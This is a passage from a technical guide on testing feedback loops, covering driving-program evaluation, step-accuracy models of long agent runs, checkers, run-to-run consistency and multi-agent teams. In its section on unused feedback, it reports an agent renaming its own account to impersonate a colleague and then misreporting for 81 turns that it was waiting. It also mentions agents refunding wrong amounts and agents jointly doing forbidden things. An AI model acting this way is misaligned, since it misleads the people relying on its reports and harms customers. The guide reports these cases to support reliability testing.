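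Small differences in the trigger can change the result. Huang and colleagues tested a database running on three servers by taking away most of the main server's processing power for a few seconds. Clients waited three seconds and retried up to four times.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load (requests per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
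| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that stayed overloaded, clients made about 20,000 attempts a second, and only about 600 succeeded. The paper shows one run per setting, so chance may have affected where the boundary fell. Still, a team that tried only a nine-second fault would have concluded that this database recovers.

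Regular testing of the live system doesn't remove the danger. Huang and colleagues also describe a Twitter service that had run for several years with frequent stress tests. During one such test on a busy day, its success rate began to fall. Operators reduced the load twice, until it was more than 20% lower than before the peak, but the success rate kept falling and recovered only after they restarted the service. A longer queue of requests had filled more memory, so the computers spent more time clearing it and less time handling requests, which made the queue even longer.

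A staged release can miss a loop that becomes dangerous only at full scale. If the shop in the retry example let 1% of its clients use the three-attempt rule, those clients would normally send 8 requests a second, or 24 if every attempt failed. The total load would rise from 800 to at most 816, which the server could easily handle, so the rule would seem harmless.

### Why recorded drives are an easy test

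Researchers have measured both open-loop and closed-loop performance for many driving programs. In a typical open-loop test, a program receives camera images recorded while a person drove and plans the car's path for the next few seconds. Testers then measure how far this path is from the one the person took. The program's plan doesn't affect the next image, which shows the road from where the person drove.

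When a program steers a real car slightly too far left, its next view of the road is shifted left too. If its training data came from people who stayed in the middle of the lane, it may handle this unfamiliar view less well and drift further. A program with a small average error on recordings can therefore still drive off the road.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), gave a limit on how much worse this can make a program that imitates an expert. Let a run have T steps, each with a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average chance per step that the program acts differently from the expert, measured in situations that the expert meets. Then

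```
program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + εT²
```

Until its first mistake, the program meets the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first mistake happens at a given step is therefore no more than the error rate measured for that step. In the worst case, the mistake spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. With an average error rate of ε over T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most εT².

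Suppose ε is one in a thousand. The program makes 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step test on recordings and 0.2 in a 200-step test. If every mistake is permanent when the program drives, it loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step run and nearly four times as many, 18.8, in a 200-step run.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss. If the car always returned to normal within five steps of a mistake, the average loss would be at most 0.5 steps in the shorter run and 1 in the longer one, so it would grow only in proportion to length. The limit also depends on measuring ε in the right conditions, and recordings from sunny highways can't supply it for snowy streets. When ε is large, the limit is too high to be useful. If ε is 10%, for example, the limit for a 100-step run is 1,000 lost steps.

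Driving benchmarks usually report a distance in meters instead of ε, which causes another problem. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that tests on recordings often penalize acceptable alternatives. If the recorded driver passed a parked van before an oncoming car arrived, a program that waits for the car first may receive a large error even though waiting is safe.

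### Comparing recorded, simulated and real drives

Felipe Codevilla, Antonio López and colleagues found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two driving programs with the same error on recorded data could drive very differently in a simulator. Choosing the recordings and the error measure more carefully made scores on recorded data better predictors of driving in the simulator.

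Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two later warnings in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Daniel Dauner and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between the usual distance errors and closed-loop driving, and the program that did best on recordings in a 2023 competition drove poorly when its actions affected what happened next. In another study, a simple network matched the best programs on a popular set of recordings although it received only the car's speed and acceleration and could not see the road. Presumably it did well because cars mostly keep moving as they were.

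Wang and colleagues at Bosch then compared the published distance errors of seven newer programs on recordings with their driving scores in Bench2Drive, a simulator test in which other cars react. The program with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the scores in their table yield about −0.14. Neither value is statistically significant, and with only seven programs, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

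A better measure gave a very different result. NAVSIM, a benchmark that also uses recordings, checks whether the next four seconds of a plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make good progress, rather than comparing the planned path with the human driver's. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of eight programs, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. So an open-loop test can predict a closed-loop ranking well if it measures the right things. The sample is small, though, and a correct ranking doesn't show that the best program is good enough to drive.

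One program, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in the simulator. It had the best safety scores on recordings, but according to Wang and colleagues, its caution made it lose points for driving too slowly when it had to complete a route. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, explains that recordings don't show this trade-off because they fix the car's progress, so a cautious program reaches the end as quickly as an aggressive one. In the benchmark's own closed-loop test, two programs got nearly the same overall score, one by driving aggressively and the other by breaking fewer rules.

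Even a good simulator only approximates real driving. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives with simulations of the same scenes, using the same driving program for both. Across 138 events at intersections and 75 on curves, the correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the center of the lane.

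A simulator's results can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If its only error were to make every gap between cars a meter too wide, the correlation would be perfect. The researchers therefore use matched pairs of real and simulated drives to correct the average from a larger number of simulated ones. By their calculation, 138 real drives and 781 simulated drives gave as precise an estimate of the average closest distance at intersections as 807 real drives would have. But they acknowledge that one can learn little about rare crashes from an average. Their simulated and real results for a four-legged robot had a correlation of only 0.07, so a team needs to check how well simulation matches reality for each new system.

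Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched tests with a small car on indoor tracks. One driving program turned camera images directly into steering. The other located obstacles with lidar, which measures distance using light, and then planned a path around them. The researchers also tried two arrangements that combine a real car with a simulator. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the car moved for real but its driving program received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, the program received real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs:

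| Program and track | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In simulation, one program that worked failed and two that did not work passed. Using a real car with artificial sensor data helped little. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all three cases, but it needs the car, the room and a tracking system. The tests used few runs and a toy-sized car, so the exact rates mean little for road vehicles.

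To find out why the lidar program failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The program then passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so the fault was in its obstacle detection. The fault had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied perfect sensor data. Only the closed-loop runs showed that the car would crash, and the researchers located the fault by replacing one part.

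Better images may narrow this gap. In preliminary work, *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares an ordinary simulator with one that uses images reconstructed from real scenes. A driving program that had driven a course in reality never completed it in the ordinary simulator, but completed every run with the reconstructed images.

### How a closed-loop test can mislead

By supplying perfect lidar data, the simulator left out something the real system would respond to, as the flight simulator in Graz left out the dip of the aircraft's nose. Testers can look for such omissions by comparing matched runs, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did, and by checking what each arrow in their own drawing of the loop carries. A simulator that matches reality in easy tests may still be wrong in hard ones. In the Lambertenghi study, when the obstacles stood in plain view on straight parts of the same track, both programs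 passed every run under all four methods.

Some tests close only part of the loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator updates the car's view as it moves, but the other cars repeat recorded paths. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports results from a driving challenge that works the same way. In such a test, the car can see the effects of its own steering errors and correct them. But if it brakes early, a recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If it forces its way into a gap, nobody brakes or swerves in response. The test can therefore be too harsh or too lenient, but it is still useful for checking whether a car can stay on the road.

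Scripted customers create the same problem for the refund agent. A script that answers every refusal with the same message can't show whether real customers would give up, complain or invent a better story. A script with several branches would still contain only the reactions the shop expected.

A closed-loop test can also let other cars react without measuring what happens to them. *Ego2Flow* (2026) scores driving programs by their effect on the surrounding traffic. LEAD, a learned program that does well on the single-car measures in Bench2Drive, scored below two simple rule-based drivers. The comparison somewhat favors those two, because they get the exact position of everything from the simulator, while LEAD works from sensor data. Even so, a car could complete its route smoothly while causing a traffic jam behind it, and a score for that car alone would not show the jam.

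The test also needs to be long enough. A four-second plan is too short to show whether a car that drifts will find its way back to the lane. If a stress test ends when the surge does, testers can't tell whether the server will recover or stay down all day. Testers can estimate how long each loop in their drawing takes to go around, then run the test for several times as long as the slowest one. A lost payment confirmation affects the refund agent within seconds, but customers may need weeks to tell each other which explanations win refunds, so the shop will learn nothing about the second loop if it watches its first live claims for only a day.

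## Testing one agent over whole runs

A run is everything that happens from the start to the end of an agent's task, including each action and what the agent observes after it. The refund agent might take ten steps to settle a claim, while a coding agent may take hundreds to finish a program. Because whole runs are slow and expensive to test, developers may prefer to test single steps and calculate from the results how often a run will succeed.

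### Predicting a run from its steps

Let step accuracy, p, be the chance that an agent gets a step right. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that successes are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. A run of t steps is then perfect with probability pᵗ, which is Lusser's law with steps in place of parts. The run length at which a share s of runs are still perfect is

```
t = ln s / ln p
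```

At p = 0.99, half of all runs survive ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Half of runs survive about | 90% of runs survive about |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 95% | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter more than they seem. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show in a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete runs ten times as long with the same chance of success. They present constant, independent accuracy as a simplification, then test whether real models behave that way.

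### A long task made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. They tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

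All the models except the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95% or less. At 99% accuracy, half of the runs would have reached turn 69 without a mistake.

The models looked even better when tested on smaller pieces of the task. They did much better at looking up numbers and at adding them when each was tested separately than when they had to do both together. The first turn is also unrepresentative of the rest because the total starts at 0. The model only has to repeat the number it looked up, and real addition begins on the second turn.

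### Long histories and earlier mistakes

The models also became less accurate as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly added the new number to its own previous total, so one mistake didn't automatically make every later turn wrong. The decline could have come from the length of the conversation, whatever it contained, or from earlier mistakes leading to more mistakes.

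The researchers separated these effects by replacing a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

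Larger models were better at handling long runs but not at handling mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained planted errors.

Switching on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode removed the second effect. The models were then about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or because the models' input no longer includes their reasoning from earlier turns. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

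Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. Using reasoning, GPT-5 could correctly add 2,176 numbers at least 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions if errors are independent. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how much reasoning matters.

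Another remedy was to show a model only its most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but the refund agent can't safely work without what the customer wrote at the start. *LEAD* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on long puzzles. Isolating the steps from one another improved reliability more than shortening the context alone, but the model still needed to see some nearby steps to correct errors.

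### Later tests of the same effects

Several later experiments also found that earlier mistakes do harm. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied how many of a model's earlier statements in a long answer were correct, and this changed the accuracy of what the model wrote next. Length had a separate effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reported that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can lead a model to make mistakes even on problems it would otherwise answer confidently. It is therefore too early to assume that the problem disappeared with the models of 2025.

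For agents, the earlier mistake is often a failed action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) showed six small models a tool call that had just failed, along with the error message. The models then wrote exactly the same call on 19% of items, compared with 0% before they had seen it fail. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, whatever the error message said. A refund agent with this habit could keep resubmitting a payment order that the payment service has rejected.

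It is harder to say how often self-conditioning makes agents fail at realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's annotated failures for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). They warn that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

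The most recent models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well models build working 3D worlds in code, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the decline depends on the harness as well as the model. Scores would fall on longer tasks even if step accuracy stayed constant, so a falling score alone isn't evidence of self-conditioning.

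### Scoring an agent's skills separately

A single score per turn can't show which skill is failing. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, therefore gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and scored several skills at every step. The model had to number each record, copy its code, add two numbers, and say whether the code had appeared before. It answered without reasoning first, and its own answers stayed in its history. In 20 runs, the skills behaved very differently:

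| Skill | Over 400 steps | With irrelevant text before each record |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering the records | No errors in 8,000 steps | Went wrong in all 20 runs |
| Copying the code and adding | Errors roughly steady, at about 0.4% of steps | No clear change |
| Recognizing repeated codes | Error rate rose from 0.19% to 1.1% after step 200 | No clear change |

The model didn't become worse at recognizing a code it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. But late in a run, some codes came back after 150 or 300 steps, and the model often missed those. It also more often mistook new codes for old ones, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. The long run had changed the skill's operational profile, so a short test would have missed the hardest inputs.

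Serval also planted a mistake by adding 10 to the record number in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model still did each later step correctly, adding 1 every time. Sinha and colleagues' scoring method would count those steps as right, although every resulting number was wrong. A test of single steps needs to check the agent's record of the situation as well as its latest change to that record.

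When the harness inserted the correct number before every record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. With irrelevant text present, the count went wrong within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. It had no effect in 5 of the 15 runs that went wrong, and in 4 others the count recovered but later went wrong again. These reminders came from a program that always had the correct number, and a deployed agent may not have such a program.

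A change that helps one skill can damage another. Listing the codes that had already appeared reduced recognition errors to about a quarter, but it also made the numbering fail in all 20 runs. A developer who tested only recognition would have called this change an improvement. The experiment covers one artificial task and small models from one family, so it is better evidence that such side effects exist than of how common they are.

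### Do linked errors make long runs better or worse?

An agent's steps are clearly not independent, but researchers draw different conclusions from this. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) point out that "a confused agent tends to stay confused" and expect long runs to go worse than if errors were independent. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying the step accuracies underestimates the chance of a perfect run when successes are positively correlated. Both conclusions can be right because they hold different things fixed.

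Suppose first that the accuracy of each step, averaged over all runs, stays at 95%. If the steps are independent, 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of ten-step runs are perfect. Now suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a step accuracy of 99%, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but 65% of runs are perfect. At the extreme, the agent gets either every step in a run right or every step wrong, and 95% of runs are perfect. As with two parts in series, correlation concentrates the same number of mistakes in fewer runs.

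Confusion does its damage by lowering step accuracy. Take an agent that is 99% accurate until its first mistake, and compare two versions of it over 100 steps:

| | Stays at 99% after a mistake | Falls to 80% after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect runs | 37% | 37% |
| Average number of mistakes | 1 | 8 |
| Runs with three mistakes or fewer | 98% | 43% |

The share of perfect runs is the same because a perfect run contains no mistake to react to. How the agent behaves after a mistake matters a great deal if the task allows a few errors or someone can repair them later, but not if a single error ruins the task.

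The second agent is right on about 92% of all its steps. A tester who raised this average to the power of 100 would predict one perfect run in 4,000, but more than one run in three is perfect. Testing only the first few steps can make the prediction too high, because accuracy may fall as the history grows. The tester needs the accuracy at each step, measured in runs that have had no errors so far. Multiplying those figures gives the exact chance of a perfect run, as it did for parts without a loop.

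Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake, because its history contained no errors before the first mistake. The first mistake must have another cause, such as the growing history or the real addition involved in later steps. Self-conditioning does help explain why average accuracy across all runs kept falling, since many of those runs had already gone wrong.

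Lin and colleagues measured how the steps of two models playing ALFWorld depended on one another, and found positive correlation between steps in both. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the average step accuracies was always lower than the actual share of perfect runs. In a separate test on chained questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. The correlation may be stronger when an agent acts on an environment and its later steps depend on the results.

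*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Postman, reports a larger gap. It tested 19 models on requests to simulated online services, both as single subtasks and in chains of up to 20. Models passed the 20-subtask chains 33 percentage points more often than the product of their subtask scores predicted.

Part of this gap comes from how the benchmark grades chains. A model gives one final answer for a whole chain but one for each single subtask, so multiplying the subtask scores counts the risk of a badly delivered answer 20 times. That risk is considerable, since 77% of failed runs, excluding chains that no model passed, put the simulated service into the correct state and failed only in delivering the answer. An efficient model can also skip some of the nominal subtasks, because the grader checks only the earlier results that later ones depend on. The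 comparison therefore shows that multiplying scores can badly mislead, but it is weak evidence of correlation between steps.

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. On software tasks, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so the kind of task matters as well as its length. We can't conclude that correlated errors caused the fall, because the longer tasks were different tasks from the shorter ones.

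### When a checker helps

Feedback can also help an agent correct its mistakes. A coding agent that runs a program's tests can notice a bug it has just introduced and fix it. Here, a checker is anything that examines a step and can have it redone, such as a set of tests, a second model or a person.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a checker with four numbers:

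- the catch rate c, the chance that it flags a wrong step
- the repair rate r, the chance that a flagged wrong step gets fixed
- the false-alarm rate f, the chance that it flags a correct step
- the breakage rate b, the chance that "fixing" a correct step spoils it

With the checker in place, step accuracy becomes

```
p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr
```

The first term covers steps that were right and stay right, and the second covers mistakes that the checker catches and the agent repairs. The checker helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb, meaning that it repairs more steps than it spoils.

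Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 95%, so that 60% of its ten-step runs succeed. Here is what two different checkers would do:

| | Careful checker | Poor checker |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate c | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Repair rate r | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate f | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Breakage rate b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistakes repaired per 1,000 steps | 30 | 7.5 |
| Correct steps spoiled per 1,000 steps | 9.5 | 47.5 |
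| New step accuracy | 97.05% | 91% |
| Ten-step runs that succeed | 74% | 39% |

The poor checker flags one correct step in ten. The agent gets 19 steps right for every one it gets wrong, so the checker raises about two false alarms for every wrong step.

A checker can also become harmful when the agent improves. If step accuracy rises to 99%, the careful checker repairs only 6 wrong steps per 1,000 and spoils almost 10 correct ones. Ten-step runs would succeed 90% of the time without the checker and 87% with it. A team that upgrades its model needs to test the checker again, even if the checker hasn't changed.

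Checking the same step repeatedly doesn't necessarily help either. If the four rates stay the same on every pass, accuracy moves toward cr/(cr + fb), where repairs and spoiled steps balance. This is about 98% for the careful checker and 75% for the poor one, whatever the agent's starting accuracy.

### How good are real checkers?

The most detailed measurement of these rates comes from Dastidar and the team at Leni, who tested the AI business analyst that Leni sells. The agent edits a spreadsheet, separate software recalculates it, and a small specialized model checks the results against the request. On 397 spreadsheet tasks, the agent made 40 errors. The checker caught 8 of them, and the agent repaired 6 of those. The checker raised no false alarms on the 357 correct spreadsheets.

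This gives a catch rate of 0.20 and a repair rate of 0.75 for whole tasks. If the same rates applied to each step in the ten-step example, success would rise from 60% to 65%. On the full set of 400 tasks, checking added 1.5 percentage points. The whole system scored 11 points above the bare model, and most of the difference came from better instructions and surrounding software.

The choice of checker seems to matter. When the model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the comparison, the number of repaired tasks fell from 6 to 2. This result comes from a single run, and the paper notes that no equally powerful model from another developer was tested. The smaller checker might have done better because it was independent or because Leni had trained it for this job.

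Independent researchers describe the same trade-off. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures how often a revision corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one, rates that correspond to cr and fb. It notes that Liu and Meng had separately arrived at the same two rates and tested them on other models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less accurate. This fits what happened when Sinha and colleagues had models recheck the running total at every turn. Some improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and others made arithmetic errors while checking.

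Outside feedback has worked better. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers, including work on TravelPlanner, which asks for trip plans that satisfy many constraints at once. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and such models combined with formal checking programs and critics reached about 65%. A program can check a budget exactly, but the refund agent has no equally exact way to check whether a customer's story is true.

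*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer mistakes but that the mistakes they do make are harder for them to correct. If so, switching to a stronger model could lower the catch rate. This is still a hypothesis, but it is another reason to measure the checker again with each model.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a correction. *When to Intervene?* (2026) records recognizing an error and recovering from it separately, because an agent may continue in a way that resolves the problem without acknowledging it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), agents openly rejected a wrong claim more often when the researchers presented it as coming from outside than when it appeared in the agent's own thoughts, though they often worked out the right answer silently in both cases. Counting explicit admissions of error in a transcript would therefore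 underestimate how often an agent recovers.

### Feedback that nobody uses

A run often already contains the information needed to correct a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Turner's account. It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The system showed the agent evidence of its mistake twice.

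Researchers at Villanova University examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came about 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool raised some kind of alarm in 31% of runs, but no response undid the damage.

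We can't use these figures to estimate how often agents recover, because the study included only runs that failed. Also, a language model, Claude, labeled the runs, reading each one only once. Even so, the results suggest that making more information available may help little if nothing requires the agent to use it. Testers can test for this problem by planting a mistake early in a run, making sure contrary evidence appears later, and checking whether the agent changes course.

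### Will the agent do the same thing tomorrow?

Agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. An agent with an 80% success rate might always solve the same 80% of tasks, or it might solve every task four times out of five. The first kind is easier to manage because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, while the second may fail on any run of any task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures to capture such differences. They group them under consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. Their measure of outcome consistency runs a task several times, finds the share p̂ of runs that succeed, and calculates

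```
consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²
```

before averaging over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, including refunds. Outcome consistency was low throughout, even though they turned off random sampling wherever they could. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

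Over those two years, the overall reliability score improved much less than accuracy did, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Newer models gave confidence estimates that were closer to their actual accuracy on average. On GAIA, though, they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, which an agent would need to do to check its own work.

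Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the remaining 1% could still get a high average score. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. They used only one harness for each benchmark and just 26 of τ-bench's tasks, after other researchers had found errors in many of the rest. The results may not hold for other kinds of work.

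The outcomes of repeated runs at the same task are also correlated. Khanal and colleagues cite a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks on the first attempt and 25% of tasks on all eight attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 61% chance of success, it would have completed only 2% of tasks on all eight. Some tasks are easier for it than others, so its successes are concentrated on those.

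The choice of measure can change which agent looks best. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each task. The share of tasks solved at least once differed by no more than 7 percentage points between models, but the share solved every time differed by as much as 44. For a coding agent, solving a task once in five attempts may be enough if the program's tests can identify the version that works. The refund agent has only one chance to pay the right amount to the right customer, so the shop should care much more about how many tasks it solves every time.

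## Testing several agents together

The shop could divide its refund agent's work among three agents. One writes to customers, another looks up their past orders and claims, and a third decides whether to pay. All three write notes to a shared memory. Even if each agent passes its own tests, once deployed it will receive inputs that no tester chose, because the other two agents wrote them.

### What joining agents adds

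If the agent that writes to customers misreads a delivery date, the agent that makes decisions receives the wrong date as a fact. Because the agents share memory, one false note can also mislead all three at once, so a vote among them would offer little protection.

New connections may form while the system runs. Richard and colleagues point out that agents may choose their own sources and tools, and that subagents may join after a system is certified. The drawing that testers used to find the loops then no longer matches the system. They also warn that outputs can be valid separately but conflict when combined. For example, one of the shop's agents might promise a replacement while another refunds the same parcel.

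According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, interactions between agents can make existing failures more or less common and create new kinds of failure. Spera proved that agents may be able to do something forbidden together even if each is safe alone.

### One agent or several?

The largest controlled comparison here is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they later revised. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. With five arrangements of agents, this gave 260 configurations. (One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks.)

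- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralized agents debate with one another until they agree.
- Centralized agents report to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but their members can also exchange some messages directly.

Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so each agent in a larger team had less computation to use. The experiment therefore measured the effect of dividing a fixed budget among agents, and teams with a larger total budget might do better.

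The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Their members could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time. On Minecraft planning, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent agents cut the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

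### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams. This can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents already failed on about 53% of tasks.

The figures are for trace-level amplification. The researchers define this as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures, and estimate it from the text that the agents produce during a run. Task-level amplification is simpler:

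```
task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate
```

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they publish give slightly lower values:

| Arrangement | Average success | Trace-level amplification | Failure rate compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
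| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

On average, independent agents failed on 18% more tasks than single agents did, and the other teams failed about as often as single agents. The results varied widely by task. Centralized teams failed about 0.57 times as often as single agents on financial analysis, and independent agents failed about 1.92 times as often as single agents on Minecraft planning.

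It is also unclear what the trace-level measure captures. Independent agents have the highest value even though they exchange no messages, and the researchers' classification of errors found no coordination failures among them. Trace-level amplification had no statistically significant relationship with performance once the analysis accounted for the other measures (p = 0.658). But the analysis used one value per arrangement across all benchmarks, so it could reveal little about this relationship.

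### Predicting the best arrangement

The same researchers built a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would perform. On configurations they had held back, it explained about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so measurements of how the agents worked together added very little to the predictions.

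The full model was much better at choosing between arrangements. It identified the best of the five in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Choosing only requires ranking the arrangements correctly, so a model can do it well even if its predicted scores are far off. A designer could use such a model to decide which team to build first, but not to promise a success rate. The held-back cases came from the same six benchmarks. Two of these used only 20 tasks per configuration, so some of the "best" arrangements may have won by luck.

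The finding that held up best in the researchers' statistical checks was that adding agents usually brought no benefit when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. However, a low score for the single agent did not guarantee that a team would help. Single agents succeeded on only 34% of command-line tasks, and centralized teams succeeded on 28%. Developers can start by testing one agent, but that test alone isn't enough to decide whether to add more.

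### Do failures begin within agents or between them?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 types. Six experts helped develop the categories, and a language model then labeled 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The 14 types fall into three groups:

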